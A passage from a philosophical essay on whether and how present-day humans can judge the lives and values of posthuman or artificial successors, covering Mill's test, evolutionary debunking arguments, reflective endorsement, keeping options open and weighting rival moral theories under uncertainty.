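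Paul suggests that you can choose on other grounds, such as whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. That may be enough for one person deciding about her own life, but it is a much weaker reason for deciding what trillions of other minds will be like, since they would have to live with the result.

#### Asking those who have known both

To judge something they haven't experienced, people usually ask someone who has. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill held that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all who know both decidedly prefer it. He thought such people would rather be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig, and that the pig could disagree only because it knew just its own kind of life.

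Bostrom uses a similar test to argue that we may underrate lives unlike our own. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with paraplegia, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He also cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41% would not give up any time in their current health for a shorter life in excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. The people who answered on their behalf expected them to give up significantly more time.

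These findings are a good reason to distrust a healthy outsider who calls a restricted life worthless. But Bostrom notes that if fear of death is irrational, people close to death may be worse judges of the value of an extra year of life. His argument about talent has a similar problem. Gifted musicians seem keener than other people to become even more musical, perhaps because they know how good being musical is. But they may have cared unusually strongly about music to begin with, and become gifted because this led them to practise a lot.

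The test works best for successors who used to be human. An emulation would remember human life, and so might someone who had gradually enhanced herself. An artificial mind that wasn't copied from a human would know only its own side of the question, like Mill's pig. Even remembering human life may not be enough to judge it. Most adults have played hide-and-seek, but a forty-year-old who finds it dull isn't a better judge of it than a six-year-old. He has lost whatever made it exciting. An enhanced successor who looked back on human friendship and found it dull might have lost something similar.

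#### Values we may already have

Bostrom also argues that there may be valuable emotions which human brains can't produce. Young children can't understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, and we may be just as unable to understand the value of these emotions. In an earlier paper (2003), he makes the stronger claim that such states could already be among our values. He relies on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for us if we would be disposed to value it once we were fully acquainted with it. A music lover who has never heard Bach's Mass in B Minor may already value it in this sense.

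Andrés Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), objects that this treats an unknown as a reason, which it can't be. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Nicholas Agar, posthumans with a better sense of smell might find the scent of dog excrement a fine pleasure. It doesn't follow that we value it now, or that parents should alter their children to love it. Lewis's theory can also rule out values we now hold, if full acquaintance with something else would make us stop caring about them. Vaccari concludes that posthumanity has no moral force in debates about human enhancement. That conclusion counts equally against people who reject enhancement because they expect the result to be dreadful.

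Part of Vaccari's argument is about prediction. Posthumanity would result from countless decisions by people with different values, so nobody can tell what they are agreeing to. A greater capacity also may not benefit anyone. He repeats the example of Cynthia, whose unusual empathy could have made her a kind social worker but instead helps her cheat pensioners. These are good reasons to doubt that enhancement will go well, but they don't show that we couldn't recognise a good result.

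The rest concerns understanding, and here his conclusion seems too strong. He grants that someone can have reasons to try kite-surfing without knowing what it's like, because she knows it's safe and that she enjoys flying. We know some similar things about possible successors. A life without dementia would be better in a way we understand, whatever else it contained.

Vaccari is right that we can't use the parts of a post-human future we can't imagine at all to choose between changes, since gills, wings and a new sense of smell would all open up unfamiliar experiences. At most, those parts give us a reason to explore, which is strongest when volunteers can try a change and reverse it. The same applies to the suffering Metzinger describes that humans have no concept for.

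### Authority

Even if we understood a successor's life completely, someone could ask why our opinion of it should count. There are three main answers. Moral realists hold that there are facts about what is good which don't depend on anyone's opinion. Others hold that the right judgment is the one we would endorse after full and careful reflection. The third answer is that each era can judge only by its own standards.

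#### Facts about value

If realism is true, both we and our successors could be wrong about what is valuable, so we need some reason to think that our values match the facts. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. If selection had nothing to do with the moral facts, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to match them. Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive these facts. But a simpler explanation of why parents value their children's survival is that parents who cared for their children left more descendants, which would have happened whether or not there were any moral facts.

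Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Minds that competed in the toil world might feel just as sure of duties that seem equally strange to us.

A realist can reply that evolution also gave us a general ability to reason, which has taken us far beyond what our ancestors needed in mathematics and might do the same in ethics. If so, more intelligent successors could be better moral judges than we are. According to *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts this, because it would require sufficiently intelligent minds to converge on the moral truth. Mathematicians who start from different places tend to agree about proofs, while moral philosophers have reached much less agreement, though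 they may have had less time to reach it.

#### What we would endorse on reflection

Street concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things. On this view, we can still be mistaken about what is valuable, because we may not have thought through what our own values imply. The reflection view therefore allows for moral progress without requiring facts that nobody can detect.

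Yudkowsky's position in *Value is Fragile* is close to this. He would judge the future by human morals together with human "metamorals", roughly the standards people use to revise their morals. He would welcome successors unlike us, even ones whose pleasures he couldn't begin to empathise with. But he points out that the wish for a strange and wonderful future is itself a human value, and that most possible minds wouldn't share it. If nobody who cares about such a future can influence what happens, he expects the result to be dull and worthless.

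In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) asks whether this argument also condemns most humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would endorse futures that Yudkowsky considers nearly worthless, such as one endlessly repeated experience or life in experience machines. Classical and negative utilitarians agree about most ordinary cases. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, would prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison with train lines that share a track through several stations and then end on opposite sides of the map.

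These people might still disagree after reflection. Carlsmith suggests that human minds are messy collections of impulses, and that the values we end up with may depend on the order in which we sort them out. Someone who insists on exactly the right values may then trust only his own, and finally only the ones he has now, because a book or a love affair might change them. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, because he thinks many humans would create a far better future than a machine whose only goal was making paperclips, and that small differences in values may matter less than the argument assumes.

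So it is unclear who "we" are in "what we would endorse". If people would reach different conclusions, the reflection view gives several answers. But people might still agree that many futures are bad, just as the two kinds of utilitarian agree that torture is bad.

#### Each era by its own lights

Hanson is much more relaxed about changing values. He expects competition to keep changing what his descendants want, as it changed what his ancestors wanted, and he accepts modest changes. For example, descendants who communicate by text might stop talking aloud and lose most of their interest in music. He doesn't find this terrible, and certainly not bad enough to justify a desperate attempt to prevent it.

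This seems a sensible attitude to music. Hanson doesn't claim that any change would be fine, and he has preferences about his descendants' values. A strict relativist would have to go further and say that a future is good if it's good by the standards of those who live in it. But that standard can't guide anyone choosing which successors to create. If an engineer can make minds that love bliss or minds that love contests, either kind will approve of its own world. Both worlds would therefore count as good, and so would a world of cruel minds that approved of their cruelty.

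#### A forager's view of farming

Bostrom has remarked that we might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer. If someone described the next ten thousand years of farming life to a forager and asked whether her descendants should take it up, we would be in the place of the posthuman successors.

She would hear that the first farmers will eat worse and be ill more often, that most of their descendants will take orders from landlords or kings, and that some will eventually read novels. She understands hunger and sick children as well as any farmer, but she would have little idea why novels are valuable.

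The three views treat her verdict differently. A realist would say she might be right or wrong, but would have to explain how anyone could check, since her values helped foragers survive and ours helped farmers survive. On the reflection view, we would ask what she would think if she could read the novels and live through the famines. She might still reject farming because she hated taking orders. On the relativist view, she condemns farming by her standards and the farmers approve of it by theirs, which doesn't answer the question.

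Mill's test gives a little evidence about a similar case. Benjamin Franklin wrote in a 1753 letter that settlers captured young by Native Americans often went back to them after being ransomed, while Native American children brought up among the settlers returned to their own people and could not be persuaded to leave. But many of these peoples farmed as well as hunted, and Franklin was passing on anecdotes. At most, the letter shows that some people who knew both societies didn't prefer the one with more technology.

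The forager would probably be right about the early farmers' hunger and wrong if she called modern lives worthless, though we may be biased because we descend from farmers. Her judgment seems most reliable about things that both she and the farmers have felt. Our judgments about our successors are probably also most reliable about experiences we share with them.

#### Successors who endorse a life we find horrible

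Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2010) is a message to present-day humans from an imaginary successor, who promises that anyone who visited its world for a single day would call it home. But an employer in the worst version of the toil world could have its workers write the same letter, and they might be sincere.

People's endorsement of their lives is evidence that those lives are good only if they would be less likely to endorse bad ones. Suppose a life is equally likely to be good or bad. If 90% of people with good lives say they're glad to be alive, and 30% of people with bad lives also say so, then hearing someone say it raises the probability that their life is good from 50% to 75%. If an engineer has designed a mind to say it's glad to be alive however good or bad its life is, hearing it say so leaves the probability at 50%.

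Natural selection has done something similar to us. People who clung to life under miserable conditions left more descendants than people who gave up, so our own gladness to be alive is open to the same doubt. But that gladness isn't completely fixed. People complain, leave bad marriages and sometimes wish they were dead, and they do so more often when things go badly. A successor's approval would deserve some trust if it varied in the same way, and if the successor could withdraw it without being punished or deleted.

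On a desire theory, a person's endorsement of her life can also be part of what makes it good, even if an engineer installed the desires behind that endorsement. Hedonists and objective list theorists can still disagree with the worker about how good her life is.

We should therefore ask what we find horrible about the life. If the workers are in constant pain and approve of their lives only because they were built to, hedonists and most list theorists would still judge those lives bad, and they seem right to. If the workers feel well but have no families and live only a day, our horror may come mostly from imagining ourselves in their place, as Bostrom warned. In that case it is much weaker evidence that their lives are bad, though a list theorist could still reasonably think that something is missing.

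Designers may also act wrongly by creating certain successors in certain ways, even if those successors' lives are worth living. A man who raises a child to be his contented servant wrongs her even if she grows up happy, because he shaped her wishes to suit himself.

### What judgments remain possible

#### Where theories agree

Some judgments about the far future don't depend on which theory of well-being is right. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists all agree that it is bad for a mind to feel nothing but agony that it desperately wants to end. We can judge this without predicting anything, and we understand agony from our own experience. Moral realists and anti-realists can both accept the judgment.

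Agreement among moral theories supports the claim that a future would be better without its pointless agony, but not a verdict on a future where terrible suffering and great happiness both occur. Someone who recommends only what every theory accepts will therefore have no recommendation about most futures. Even the agreement about agony disappears if we include a theory on which agony doesn't matter, so we have to judge which theories are plausible enough to count.

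#### Judging how a future comes about

We can also compare how futures might arise. We might trust a change more if people chose it with good information, could refuse it, and could later undo it. Panickssery proposes a condition of this sort, that each generation should endorse the next. Carlsmith likewise warns against focusing on how much we would like the future that a person or machine would create with unlimited power. Asking that can lead us to look for a perfect dictator, when it may be more useful to ask how to avoid having one.

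But a good process can still lead to a bad future. Suppose each generation keeps 99% of the previous generation's values and everyone approves of each step. After 500 generations, less than 1% of the original values remain. This might be moral progress or slow decay, and we can't tell which from the approvals alone. A fair process seems valuable partly because people deserve a say in their own lives and partly because it catches some mistakes, but neither reason guarantees a good outcome.

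#### Keeping options open

If later generations will understand more, we have a reason to leave them choices. If the Romans had been able to fix their values permanently, slavery might still be legal everywhere. But the benefit of waiting depends on who decides later.

Suppose that a permanent change is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. Deciding now has an expected value of 0 whether we accept or refuse. Waiting costs 1 and leaves the choice to successors, who judge correctly with probability q and then make the change if they judge it good. The expected value of waiting is

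0.5 × q × 10 − 0.5 × (1 − q) × 10 − 1 = 10q − 6

If the successors always judge correctly, waiting is worth 4. If they are right only half the time, it is worth −1. Waiting is worthwhile only if they are right more than 60% of the time. So anyone who wants to keep options open should also care whether later judges will be honest, well informed and free to disagree. Competition may close options too, and preventing that could require a world government, which might also close them.

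#### Weighing theories against each other

When theories disagree and the decision can't wait, we could give each theory a weight that matches our confidence in it. Suppose someone is 60% confident in hedonism and 40% confident that only variety and achievement matter. She scores copied bliss and a contest world with somewhat more joy than grief:

| | Copied bliss | Contest world |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism (60%) | 100 | 40 |
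| Variety and achievement (40%) | 10 | 90 |
| Weighted average | 64 | 60 |

Copied bliss comes out slightly ahead, but the two theories don't share a unit. Hedonism might let us judge that one difference in pleasure is twice as large as another, but it gives us no way to compare a unit of pleasure with a unit of achievement. If we double all the scores for variety and achievement, the theory that values them ranks everything as before, but copied bliss now averages 68 and the contest world 96, so the decision changes even though neither theory has.

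One response is to put the theories on a common scale by scoring each one's best option 1 and its worst 0. With only these two worlds, copied bliss averages 0.6 and the contest world 0.4. Now add a world of pure agony, which scores −500 under hedonism and 10 under the other theory. After rescaling, the contest world scores 0.9 under hedonism because it is so much better than agony. Copied bliss still averages 0.6, but the contest world now averages 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. It is strange that adding a world nobody would choose reverses the ranking of the other two.

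In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord favour a different scale, which gives each theory's scores the same variance. The result can still depend on which options we include, so we would need to choose a standard set beforehand. Other philosophers would avoid a common scale by imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our confidence in it. The delegates could bargain, for example by dividing up the galaxies, but this would have the same limits as trade between groups whose aims conflict.

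The weights also need justification. A realist can treat each weight as the probability that a theory is true. Someone who rejects realism might treat it as the probability that she would accept the theory after long reflection, but if reflection could lead her to different theories, there may be no fact about which one counts. Street's argument applies to the weights too, since our confidence in a theory usually rests on intuitions that evolution helped to form.

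We also cannot give scores to a theory nobody has thought of. A forager who tried this method could not have listed utilitarianism, let alone the Saturation View. She could have set aside some of her confidence for unknown theories, but without their scores she couldn't have included them in the average. The possibility of such theories would have given her a reason to put off permanent decisions, but no help with a decision she had to make at once.
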